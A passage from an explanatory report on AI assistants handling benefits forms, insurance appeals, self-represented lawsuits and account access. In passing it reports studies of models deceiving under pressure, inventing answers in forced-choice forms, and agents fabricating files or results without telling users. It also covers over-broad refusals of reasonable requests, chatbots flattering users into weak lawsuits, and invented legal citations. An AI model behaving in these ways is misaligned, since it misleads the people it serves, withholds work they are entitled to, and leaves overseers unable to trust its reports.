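| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% |
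| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% |

Two words were enough for GPT-6 Astra, whereas general warnings had done little for most of the models Köbis and colleagues tested. But Ruth shouldn't have to know to add them. Circumstances also affect how often models deceive. *DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral versions of 1,532 tasks with versions that added pressure, incentives, opportunities or conflicts. The additions increased deception in all nine models, including those that rarely deceived otherwise. An assistant working on Ruth's form at eleven at night on 30 March is under similar pressure.

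### Signing, and the rules for honest agents

Of Propel's four principles for benefits agents, "assist, don't sign" matters most here, because by signing a declaration Ruth tells the state that she has considered the answers, believes them and accepts the penalty for lying. An assistant can click the button for her, but it can't believe the answers on her behalf.

The detailed wording is weaker than the slogan, since it only rules out signing when the user hasn't seen the complete text. Read literally, this would let an agent show Ruth three screens of legal text and then tick the box itself. A better rule would also require her to agree to that text after seeing the final answers. If she tells the assistant in February to sign whatever the form says in March, she has agreed to a signature but hasn't attested to anything. Federal Medicaid rules accept electronic and recorded telephone signatures,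 so she could sign properly on her break.

Anthropic's constitution tells its Claude models not to deceive third parties on behalf of the people they work for, and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest with the other side but not represent its interests. OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec lists honesty and transparency among five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Those two values conflict when the human intends to mislead someone. An August update also clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This is directly relevant to a user who says "write that I can't work" after describing last night's shift.

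These rules don't specify how much the assistant has to volunteer. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue that an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives them good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in the purpose of their shared activity. On this account, honesty depends on the role. A benefits form exists to establish whether Ruth qualifies, so hiding her cleaning work is dishonest towards the state. At a hearing, everyone expects her advocate to stress the points in her favour and leave the agency to put its own case. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add that the social roles of AI systems remain poorly specified, so it's often unclear which standard applies. An assistant could reduce the confusion by keeping to the form-filler's role when it completes a form and taking on the advocate's only when Ruth has a dispute to argue.

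### Whether the assistant must say that it is an AI

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This covers an assistant that phones a caseworker more clearly than one that tidied the grammar in Ruth's letter. California's bot law applies to bots that mislead people to sell them something or influence a vote, so it probably wouldn't cover a call about Medicaid.

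Disclosure matters because an official may treat a hesitation or a quick "yes" as evidence about Ruth. If software produced the answer, that evidence is worthless, and the official may need to speak to Ruth. Disclosure also helps agencies trace mistakes. If one assistant misreads the income box on 4,000 forms, a state that can pick out those forms can correct them together. Propel wants governments to track AI-assisted cases for unusual patterns of denial, which would also show whether the agents' users were doing badly. California's BenefitsCal site already lets helpers mark an application as AI-assisted, and Propel suggests that agents elsewhere upload a cover page.

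On the other hand, people don't have to declare that a niece helped with their spelling. Someone with dyslexia or poor English may depend on an assistant for every letter they send, and a compulsory label would force them to reveal that. Disclosure is also hard to enforce. Some applicants would leave the label off, so any penalty for using AI would fall on those who disclosed it. And once most applicants use some AI, officials will learn very little from the label.

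Officials may plausibly treat labelled cases worse, though the evidence comes from games. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports on economic games in which a language model could take over a player's decisions. The other players reacted adversely when they knew that the model was deciding. When they didn't know whether they faced a person or a model, average payoffs were about the same as among people who knew they faced a human (0.71 and 0.69 on the study's index). Participants delegated about 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly. They generally considered open delegation appropriate, so people may approve of disclosure in principle and still be less generous to those who disclose. Caseworkers have to follow rules, which should limit the effect, but they can often choose whether to ask for more proof.

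Disclosure should probably depend on what the official could be misled about. An agent that speaks or chats in its own words should say at the start that it is an AI acting for Ruth, and should never claim to be her. An agent that fills in and sends a form should identify itself in a field visible to the agency's quality team but not to the caseworker deciding the claim. The agency could then trace faults without giving anyone a reason to treat Ruth's claim less favourably. If Ruth reads a letter the assistant drafted and adopts it as her own, she shouldn't need to disclose the assistant's help unless the institution asks. If it does ask, the assistant must not help her deny that help.

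### Four hard cases

Suppose Walter has poor eyesight but can read large print under a good lamp. He applies for a disability benefit and asks his assistant to write that he is blind. The assistant shouldn't write that, but it shouldn't just refuse either, because people often exaggerate when they doubt that the truth will be enough. It could ask what happened the last time he tried to read a medicine label. He might say that he took the wrong tablets in May, which is true and probably more persuasive than "blind". If he still insists, the assistant should tell him it won't enter that answer, leave that box for him to fill in, and offer to help with the rest. It shouldn't quietly write a milder version and let him think it did as he asked.

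A user's honest answer can damage their own claim. Joan, who has arthritis and lives in England, is claiming Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term conditions or disabilities. When asked whether she can cook, she says yes, because she made soup on Sunday. But under the rules, she counts as able to cook only if she can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as she needs to and in a reasonable time. The soup took two hours, and she couldn't hold a pan the next day. If her assistant just copies out "yes", the form will be misleading even though she answered honestly. The assistant should explain the test and ask about an ordinary week, without suggesting the answer. "How often do you manage it?" is a fair question, but "You can't really manage it, can you?" invites her to exaggerate.

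Loyalty doesn't require the assistant to answer everything the other side asks, either. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that dealt with another party on a user's behalf. Nine mostly protected the user's private information while still doing what the user asked, but three refused so broadly that they failed to carry out the user's own reasonable requests. Efforts to reduce leaks tended to increase refusals, and vice versa. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes.) Joan needs an assistant that leaves her family troubles out of the claim but still describes her bad days in detail.

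A form may also offer no true answer. Ruth's income changes every month, and an online form might make her choose "same every month" or "no income" before continuing. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how 13 models handle forced choices like this, using questions that the supplied material couldn't answer, such as the mood of replies to a post when no replies were visible. When GPT-5.5 could respond in ordinary prose, 98% of its responses said that it didn't know. When a data form required it to choose from a fixed list, it invented an answer in all 40 trials. Ten of the 13 models did so every time.

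Adding an "insufficient evidence" option solved the problem for GPT-5.5 and nearly solved it for Claude Opus 4.8, but none of the nine open-weight models used it reliably. When the field was compulsory, telling the models not to guess also failed with four of the six tested. In a similar test with customer complaints, GPT-5.5 always invented a mood for the customer when choosing from a list, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text box. According to *GapLeak*, people can often recognise an excessive question and skip it or abandon the form, but an agent may not use the same judgement. The tests used data fields rather than government forms, and newer models have since been released, but the results suggest that Ruth's assistant should look for a comments box or a paper version, and ask the office which option people with irregular pay should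 choose. If the deadline leaves no time for this, Ruth can pick the closest option and attach a note saying that her income varies. The state could fix the problem for everyone by adding "it varies" to the list.

The last case is the user who approves everything without reading it. Suppose Ruth taps "approve" four seconds after the form appears. People are generally bound by a document they signed even if they never read it, and because Ruth knows she hasn't looked, she may have taken on the risk of whatever the form says. In UK insurance law, not caring whether an answer is true counts as reckless, which puts the customer in the same position as one who lied. Reading only the assistant's summary may not protect her either. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on tasks with broken tools or mismatched sources. The agents typically guessed results,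 switched to other sources or fabricated files without telling the user. A summary from such an agent could present an invented pay slip as real.

The assistant should therefore treat a quick tap only as permission to send the form, not as confirmation that the facts are right or as an attestation. Before Ruth signs, it can ask her one question that a tap can't answer, such as what she earned in February. Separate software can check that each figure matches an existing document. If she won't answer and the deadline is close, the assistant can leave the form ready but unsigned, tell her it needs her signature, and remind her again before the office closes.

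## Disputing a decision and appealing

Suppose Ruth signs her form in time, but the state ends her cover because it has no record of her proof of income. She could appeal, but resending the pay slips may be quicker. If a state drops someone over missing paperwork and the papers arrive within 90 days, federal Medicaid rules generally require it to reconsider without a new application. Ruth should probably ask for a hearing as well. If she asks before her cover ends, the state usually has to continue it until the hearing is decided, although it may try to recover the cost if she loses. An assistant that went straight to a legal argument would miss both options.

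### From the decision letter to the last appeal

Ruth's sister Dana has a more ordinary dispute. She buys her health insurance through HealthCare.gov, the US federal marketplace, and her insurer has refused to pay $400 for a knee scan. Her assistant could help her through eight steps:

1. Read the decision and the reason for it. If the insurer thinks the scan was medically unnecessary, Dana needs evidence from her doctor. If the clinic used the wrong billing code, she needs a corrected bill.
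2. Fix the deadline. Dana has 180 days from the notice to appeal to the insurer. The assistant puts that date in her calendar, along with the date by which the insurer has to answer.
3. Find the rule. Her plan sets out when it covers scans, and the insurer has to give her the documents it relied on, free of charge, if she asks.
4. Gather evidence for each part of the rule.
5. Draft the appeal. A page is often enough for the decision, the rule, the evidence and the result she wants.
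6. Check every citation. Someone has to open each rule, study or court case, make sure it exists and make sure it supports the point.
7. File it by the route the insurer specifies, and keep proof.
8. Escalate or stop. If the insurer won't change its mind and the dispute turns on medical judgement, Dana usually has four months to ask for an independent review, which binds the insurer.

The assistant can do most of the reading, searching and filing, but only Dana's doctor can vouch for the state of her knee. The assistant should also find the rule before it drafts the letter. Otherwise it may write a page about how unfair the refusal was, when the reviewer only needs to know whether Dana tried six weeks of physiotherapy first.

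### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Few people appeal when a health insurer denies a claim. Insurers on HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19% of those received, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about three in every thousand. Insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of the appeals, so roughly a third succeeded.

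Only about 4% of the people who lost went on to an outside reviewer. Many may not know that they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, just 34% of marketplace customers knew they had a right to an external appeal.

Appeals succeed more often when an insurer has refused prior authorisation, which is approval for care before it is given. MedCity News (2026) reports the latest figures, for 2025, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Insurers reversed about 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public Medicare programme. They reversed 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in federal marketplace plans.

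These figures suggest that many more people should appeal, but they don't show that a third or two-thirds of all denials are wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case or a doctor willing to back them, so a larger share of the denials that nobody appeals may be correct.

The reasons for denial also suggest that many disputes don't need an argument. Of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials, 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. (Another 36% were "other".) If the clinic misspelled Dana's name, her assistant should ask the clinic to correct and resubmit the claim instead of writing a letter about her knee. KFF doesn't count a claim as denied if the insurer paid it after the clinic resubmitted it, so the appeal figures understate how many refusals people overcome.

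### Services that write appeals

Two American companies, Claimable and Counterforce Health, use AI to write health insurance appeals. Claimable asks patients about their condition and treatment, combines their answers with medical research and the insurer's policies, and sends the finished letter for a fee of about $40. It has focused on certain drugs and treatments that insurers often refuse to cover. Counterforce Health offers patients a free tool that reads the denial letter and the policy and drafts an appeal, but the company has mostly left filing to the patient.

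Claimable has reported that about 80% of its appeals succeed, and Counterforce Health about 70%. Both rates are well above the one-third success rate on HealthCare.gov, but the difference is little evidence of how much the software helps. Claimable chooses which treatments it handles appeals for, and it can pick those with good medical evidence. Its customers are determined enough to look for help and pay for it, and many have a doctor's support. Companies may also hear more often from customers who won. And many of these appeals concern prior authorisation, where patients and doctors in Medicare Advantage already win about two-thirds of the time.

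A success rate is a poor measure of how much a service helps. Suppose 1,000 people receive denials. Without help, 10 appeal and five win. With a free service, 100 appeal and 40 win. The success rate falls from 50% to 40%, but 35 more people get their bills paid. A company could also raise its success rate by turning away doubtful cases, including some that would have won.

To measure the effect, researchers would need a randomised trial like the one that tested help with SNAP applications in Pennsylvania. They would have to count everyone offered the service, including those who ignored the offer.

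### AI on the insurer's side

In a National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey published in 2025, 84% of participating health insurers reported using AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. Most public information about insurers' use of software concerns their original decisions rather than their replies to appeals. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a program that matched tests to diagnoses, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its review process.

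In the same year, families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged an error rate of about 90%, because the insurer had reversed roughly 90% of the denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth denied that the program makes coverage decisions. Like Claimable's 80%, the families' figure may not apply to all denials, because very few patients appealed and their cases may have been much stronger than the rest.

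An insurer could also use a language model to compare each appeal with its policy and draft the reply. Dana's assistant and the insurer's software might then exchange several letters before a person read one. The law sometimes requires a person to make the decision. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity. Dana can also ask for the independent review as soon as she qualifies for it, instead of having her assistant send the insurer another version of the same letter.

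AI could make some appeals unnecessary. KFF notes that it may reduce the administrative errors that lead to improper denials. For example, if the clinic's software caught the misspelled name before the bill went out, Dana would not need to appeal.

### What an appeal is worth

Dana might reasonably decide that $400 isn't worth the trouble. Suppose she has a 40% chance of winning and values the effort of writing the appeal herself at $180. The appeal would bring in $160 on average (40% of $400), so writing it would leave her $20 worse off. If her assistant cuts the effort to $15, the same appeal would leave her $145 better off on average. These figures are invented, but reducing the effort makes an appeal more worthwhile whatever the figures are.

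| Chance of winning $400 | Value if the effort costs $180 | Value if the effort costs $15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −$20 | $145 |
| 5% | −$160 | $5 |

Without help, Dana should appeal only if her chance of winning is above 45% ($180 / $400). With help, the threshold falls to 3.75% ($15 / $400). Even an appeal with a 5% chance of winning is then worth $5 to her on average. So the assistant makes it worthwhile for her to send decent appeals she would otherwise have dropped, but also very weak ones.

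That $5 excludes the costs to other people. If the insurer spends $60 reviewing each appeal, 20 appeals with a 5% chance of success cost it $1,200 to review and win $400 in total, on average. Where the reviewer works for a public body, other claimants may also wait longer. The $5 also excludes what Dana could lose. An appeal to an insurer is free and carries little risk, but going to court involves fees and occasionally penalties. A 1% chance of a $1,000 penalty would cost her $10 on average, turning the $5 gain into a $5 loss.

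Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, use similar reasoning in a model that adds a third option, hiring a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer would raise Dana's chance of winning from 40% to 70%, for a fee of $1,500. The best choice then depends on how much money is at stake:

| Dana's best choice | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the claim | Under $450 | Under $37.50 |
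| Pursue it herself | $450 to $4,400 | $37.50 to $4,950 |
| Hire the lawyer | Over $4,400 | Over $4,950 |

With AI, some people pursue small disputes they would have given up on, and some handle large ones without paying a lawyer. Small disputes are probably much more common, so on these figures most of the extra claims would come from people who would have given up.

The model's most doubtful assumption may be that the chance of winning is fixed. If an assistant's bad advice lowered Dana's chance of winning a $4,000 claim from 40% to 30%, she would lose $400 on average, more than twice the $165 of effort the assistant saved her.

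### More people in court without lawyers

US federal courts offer the best evidence so far of what happens when people can draft legal documents cheaply. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer rose from about 11% between 2005 and 2022 to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers stayed roughly level.

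Almost all the growth came from people bringing cases, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The share of people representing themselves rose most in the kinds of case where this was already common, such as civil rights claims and foreclosures. Many of these cases begin with a fairly standard complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The share changed little in more specialised fields such as patents.

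To look for AI in the complaints themselves, Shah and Levy drew a random sample of 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through detection software made by Pangram Labs. The software flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers and probably too few by people without lawyers, so 18% isn't the share of self-represented people who use AI.

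The courts also have more to deal with in each case. The average self-represented case used to produce 16.9 docket entries (the court's record of each motion, response, order and hearing) in its first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025 it produced 23.3. Because there were also more cases, the total number of these entries per court rose 158%. Cases with lawyers also produced 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Yet the cases didn't take longer to finish, and they ended in much the same ways as before. Judges dismissed 63% of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, up from 60%. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

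Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked more closely at 12,842 "pro se" complaints, meaning those filed by people without lawyers. He checked for three signs of AI writing: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary, and words that language models overuse. Among complaints that didn't use a court template, the share with strong signs of AI writing rose 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. He then compared these flagged complaints with the others from the same post-release period.

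| Complaints written without a court template | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| From people who had not appeared in the sample before | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended at an early stage, before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

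The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, but the flagged complaints ended in dismissal more often even though they cited more law. Cohen-Sasson suggests three possible explanations. AI may add citations without adding the facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may lead people to file weaker cases, like Dana's 5% appeal. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they may persuade people that a poor case is a good one.

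Timing could also explain part of the gap. Flagged complaints became more common over the period, so they tend to be newer. The new cases that have already finished are mostly those that ended quickly, as early dismissals do. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by comparing only cases with the same amount of time to finish, and found little change in outcomes. But their result is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's, because if 14% of complaints had a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate would rise by only about one point.

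Some people may still be better off. If more people sue and the same share win or settle, more people win or settle in total. Cohen-Sasson also points out that being heard has some value even to people who lose. But the new cases don't seem to come mainly from the poorest people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

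### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to the same tools at about the same time, but they think the pattern is hard to explain without AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that even this goes too far. It argues that filings had been rising since 2021, that household debt was growing and that people who can't pay a credit card bill can't pay a lawyer either. The biggest jump came in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting back the federal agencies that had enforced consumer and civil rights law, so more people may have had to sue for themselves.

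The debt argument is the weaker of the two. People who fall behind on debts usually end up in court as defendants, but the number of defendants without lawyers fell. The last recession didn't cause a comparable rise either, at least in the 89 court districts Zhang and colleagues studied, where the share of cases involving someone without a lawyer never went above 12.1% between 2005 and 2022. The enforcement argument is harder to dismiss because it fits both the timing and the growth in civil rights cases.

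Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, and notes that the test of Pangram's accuracy did not include legal documents. Pangram flagged only one in 800 of the complaints from before 2023, which partly fills that gap because those complaints were legal documents. Pangram may well miss edited AI text, but then the true share is higher than 18%.

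Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of AI. In each district, they compared ordinary civil cases with petitions from prisoners. Prisoners have much less access to chatbots, and most have always represented themselves. Anything that affected everyone in a district, such as a new filing fee or a backlog, should have affected both groups. By 2025, self-representation in ordinary cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points when adjusted for earlier trends.

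The increase in plaintiffs without lawyers also came mostly in cases where people have to write a complaint from scratch. In civil rights cases, their share rose from 26% to 38%. Small claims in California, which people start with a one-page form, did not increase. In appeals over Social Security benefits, the share without lawyers fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. Representatives with capped fees handle most of those appeals, so people have less reason to represent themselves.

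This makes it likely that AI explains a good part of the increase, but the comparison with prisoners doesn't rule out the effect of weaker enforcement. If federal agencies stopped pursuing lenders and employers, people outside prison would have more reason to sue and prisoners mostly wouldn't. Most of the 6.6-point rise also came in the 2025 financial year, which began only a few months before the cuts. (All three authors work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI, though their court figures don't depend on those tests.)

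### Court cases that do not exist

AI can also hurt a user's case by inventing court decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. People without lawyers have done the same. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a man who represented himself in a Missouri appeal filed a brief in which only two of the 24 case citations were genuine. He said an online consultant had prepared it. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

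Courts are sometimes more forgiving. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British woman appealed against a tax penalty and cited nine earlier decisions that seemed to support her, but none of them existed. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known this and did not punish her. She still lost the appeal, and both the tribunal and the tax authority had spent time looking for the cases.

Newer models invent citations less often, especially when they can search a legal database, but a user can't tell which citations are real just by reading the draft. The assistant should look up each case in the court's own records or a legal database, rather than check it from memory, and save a link to the passage it relies on. It should then check that the passage supports the argument, because citing a real case for a point it doesn't support can be just as misleading as inventing one. If it can't find a case,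 it should remove the citation and any argument that rests on it.

Most users can avoid much of this risk by citing less. Dana's reviewer wants to know what her plan covers and what her doctor found, and Dana probably doesn't need court cases to show that. Cohen-Sasson's results give her no reason to think more citations would improve her chances.

### Who answers for bad legal help

A pending lawsuit in Chicago tests whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for cases the chatbot helps people bring. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024 and signed a release giving up any further claims. About a year later, she wanted to reopen the case. Her lawyer declined and reminded her that the settlement was final, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* recounts from Nippon's complaint.

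According to Nippon, Dela Torre then uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and ChatGPT agreed that she had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. Nippon counted 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements after that, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. When the court turned her down, she brought a new lawsuit. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that she made more than 60 filings across the two cases, at least one with an invented citation.

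Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 (Pierga, *GPT, Esquire*, 2026), accusing it of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), it argued that Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT. The case was still pending on 9 October.

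OpenAI says ChatGPT is a tool that helps people without lawyers get access to justice, and that it can't have the knowledge or intent the law requires for interference with a contract. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tools, and that OpenAI showed the necessary intent by how it trained the model. Nippon has also quoted OpenAI's report on a hacking incident, in which the company described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways by praising ChatGPT's legal work while describing it as a program that predicts words.

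Nippon also accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. Illinois lets people represent themselves, but it doesn't let an unlicensed friend act as their lawyer, and Kalish thinks a friend who had done what ChatGPT did would plainly have broken the law. A 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from providing legal services seems to fit OpenAI better, but Nippon relied on an older law about unlicensed individuals.

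A broad win for Nippon could hurt people like Dana. If drafting an appeal counted as practising law, companies might stop their assistants from helping with any dispute, including the many that people would win. Nippon's narrower complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged Dela Torre to reopen a case after her own lawyer had told her it was over. A rule against such encouragement would protect people while still letting assistants help with drafting. But it would be harder to write and enforce than a ban, because lawyers are sometimes wrong and a second opinion can be useful.

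The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against DoNotPay, a company that sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal work. An order made final in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

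The order concerned DoNotPay's advertising, so it didn't stop the company from helping people with disputes. It also didn't address whether a chatbot practises law. But it gives other companies a reason to be careful with their claims, including success rates. A company that advertises an 80% success rate should at least say which cases it accepted and how it learned the results.

### When to stop, and when to find a lawyer

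Dela Torre asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had treated her badly. She also needed to know whether she could still win, and a sympathetic answer to the first question could easily be mistaken for an answer to the second. An assistant should answer the two questions separately. It can tell Dana that the refusal seems unfair and also that her plan doesn't cover the scan.

Some facts should make the assistant slow down before it drafts anything:

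| What the assistant finds | What it should tell the user |
|---|---|
| A signed settlement or release | The case is probably over, and only a lawyer can say whether an exception applies |
| A missed deadline | Ask for an extension if there is a good reason; otherwise look for another route, such as a new application |
| A rule that plainly excludes the claim, and no new facts | The appeal will almost certainly fail, and why |
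| A final refusal from the last reviewer | This route has ended; going to court is a separate decision with its own costs |
| A risk to the user's home, children, immigration status or liberty | Get a lawyer now, before answering or signing anything |
| A countersuit, a fraud allegation or a threat of penalties | Stop sending documents until a lawyer has read them |

Few of the rules that close a case are absolute. US courts, for example, can reopen a judgment because of fraud or new evidence, though usually only within a year. So the assistant shouldn't declare a case over just because it sees the word "settlement". It should ask to see the document, name the exception that might apply and ask whether the user has facts to support it. If the user has none and a lawyer has already said no, the assistant should say plainly that it doesn't think another motion will help.

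The assistant also has to avoid simply agreeing with the user, which is difficult because it usually hears only one side. One remedy is to write the other side's best reply before writing the appeal. Dana's assistant might find that her plan requires six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan and that she had only two. She can then look for evidence that her doctor had a good reason to hurry, or decide not to appeal. The assistant should give her a rough idea of her chances and what they depend on, but not a precise percentage unless it has data on similar appeals.

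A low chance of success isn't always a reason to stop. If Dana has a 10% chance and the appeal is free and takes only a few minutes, she should decide whether to appeal, and the assistant should help her make an honest case. But it shouldn't keep sending new versions of the same argument. After each refusal, it should ask what has changed, such as a new document, a different rule or a different reviewer. If nothing has, it should recommend stopping.

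Current models are also less reliable on long legal tasks than their fluent drafts suggest. In an October 2026 evaluation by Vals AI, cited by Zhang and colleagues, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks on a test of complex legal work. A one-page insurance appeal is much easier than most of those tasks, but a year-long court case with motions to answer and evidence to exchange may not be.

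Advice to see a lawyer doesn't help much if the person can't afford one, so the assistant should find out what help exists for that kind of case. In appeals over Social Security disability benefits, representatives usually collect a fee only if the person wins, and take it from the back payments. Someone who doesn't know this may struggle through the appeal alone because they think they would have to pay up front. Legal aid offices take some other cases for free, including many about housing and benefits.

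With the user's permission, the assistant should then book the appointment and send the papers ahead, as with any other referral. If the deadline falls before the appointment, it should ask the lawyer's office whether a short notice of appeal would protect the user's rights and, if so, help the user send it.

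## Managing accounts, and companies that block agents

Suppose Ruth keeps her Medicaid and moves to a new apartment in May. She has to give her new address to the state, her bank and her phone company, get a $90 deposit back from her old internet provider and cancel a gym membership near her old home. None of this is difficult, but she has to log in to accounts, wait on hold and follow up when nobody answers. An assistant could do most of these tasks if Ruth can give it the right access and the companies are willing to deal with an assistant.

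### What access each job needs

| Job | What the assistant needs | A sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change an address | Permission to edit contact details | This change only, with an alert to Ruth's existing phone number |
| Track deadlines | Read-only access to email | Messages from companies Ruth has named |
| Chase a refund | The account number and a way to send messages | No power to accept less than $90 |
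| Wait on hold | The company's number and the reason for the call | Pass the call to Ruth when a person answers |
| Negotiate a bill | The bill and permission to discuss it | No new contract without her approval |
| Cancel a subscription | Power to end that subscription | One named service, from a stated date |

Sharing a password is the easiest way to give an agent access, and usually the worst. An agent with Ruth's phone company password can do anything she can, including changing the email address on the account and locking her out. The company's records will show the agent's actions only as Ruth's. To take back access, she has to change the password and sign out every device.

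Ruth can avoid handing over her password by logging in herself. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says the agent pauses at a login and asks the user to take control of its browser. OpenAI says it doesn't capture passwords the user types then, although screenshots and browsing history stay in the conversation until the user deletes them. After the login, the agent works inside the user's session. Websites recognise a logged-in customer by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request, and Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, points out that an agent sharing the user's cookies and passwords is "basically the user". Logging in herself therefore does little to limit what the agent can do before the session ends.

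Some companies offer a delegated log-in, which gives a helper a separate user name and narrower powers. The company can then record the helper's actions separately from Ruth's and remove the helper without affecting her access. Banks and phone companies designed these arrangements for spouses and carers, but the arrangements would also work well for software.

A limited token, which gives even narrower access, is a digital key that a company issues to another program for stated purposes after the customer approves. OnePay, a financial company, lets customers connect Claude, ChatGPT or Dots to retrieve information about their spending, credit score or rewards. With a token that only reads transactions, Ruth's assistant can see that her gym charged her again in July but can't cancel her membership.

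Account access is least orderly over the phone. A company usually identifies a caller by asking for an account number and the answer to a security question, so anyone who has both can pass. Ruth could tell the company in advance that an assistant may discuss her refund, but many companies have no way to record that permission when the assistant is software.

Whatever the method, Ruth should be able to see what the agent changed, when, and which approval it relied on. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users of connected apps can refuse an action, allow it once, allow future low-risk actions on the same account or, for some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. "Allow low-risk actions" would suit refund messages, but OpenAI decides what counts as low risk, and software may treat an address change as low risk if it has no record that Ruth's bank posts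 new cards to that address.

Even after Ruth disconnects an app, the agent may still be logged in to her account if she once signed in through the agent's own browser. This is why OpenAI advises people to clear the browser's data after sensitive work. She can check for a remaining session in her account's list of signed-in devices.

### What Dots and Muse do

Two large companies now sell agents for this kind of continuing work. On 2 December, OpenAI made its agents, called Dots, available to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects.

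OpenAI controls purchases more tightly than most other actions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that started in November with American subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. The user adds a card once. When a Dot finds something to buy, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet pays with a token in place of the card number and produces a record. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to approve purchases in advance within limits on spending, category and time. Those limits would suit a weekly grocery order but would be less useful for a subscription, where the first payment may be $1 and the problems come later.

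Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. It sends emails, shops and books travel. It also phones businesses and gives the user a transcript of the call. In November Meta announced a calling feature for paying subscribers, which can also wait on hold (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*).

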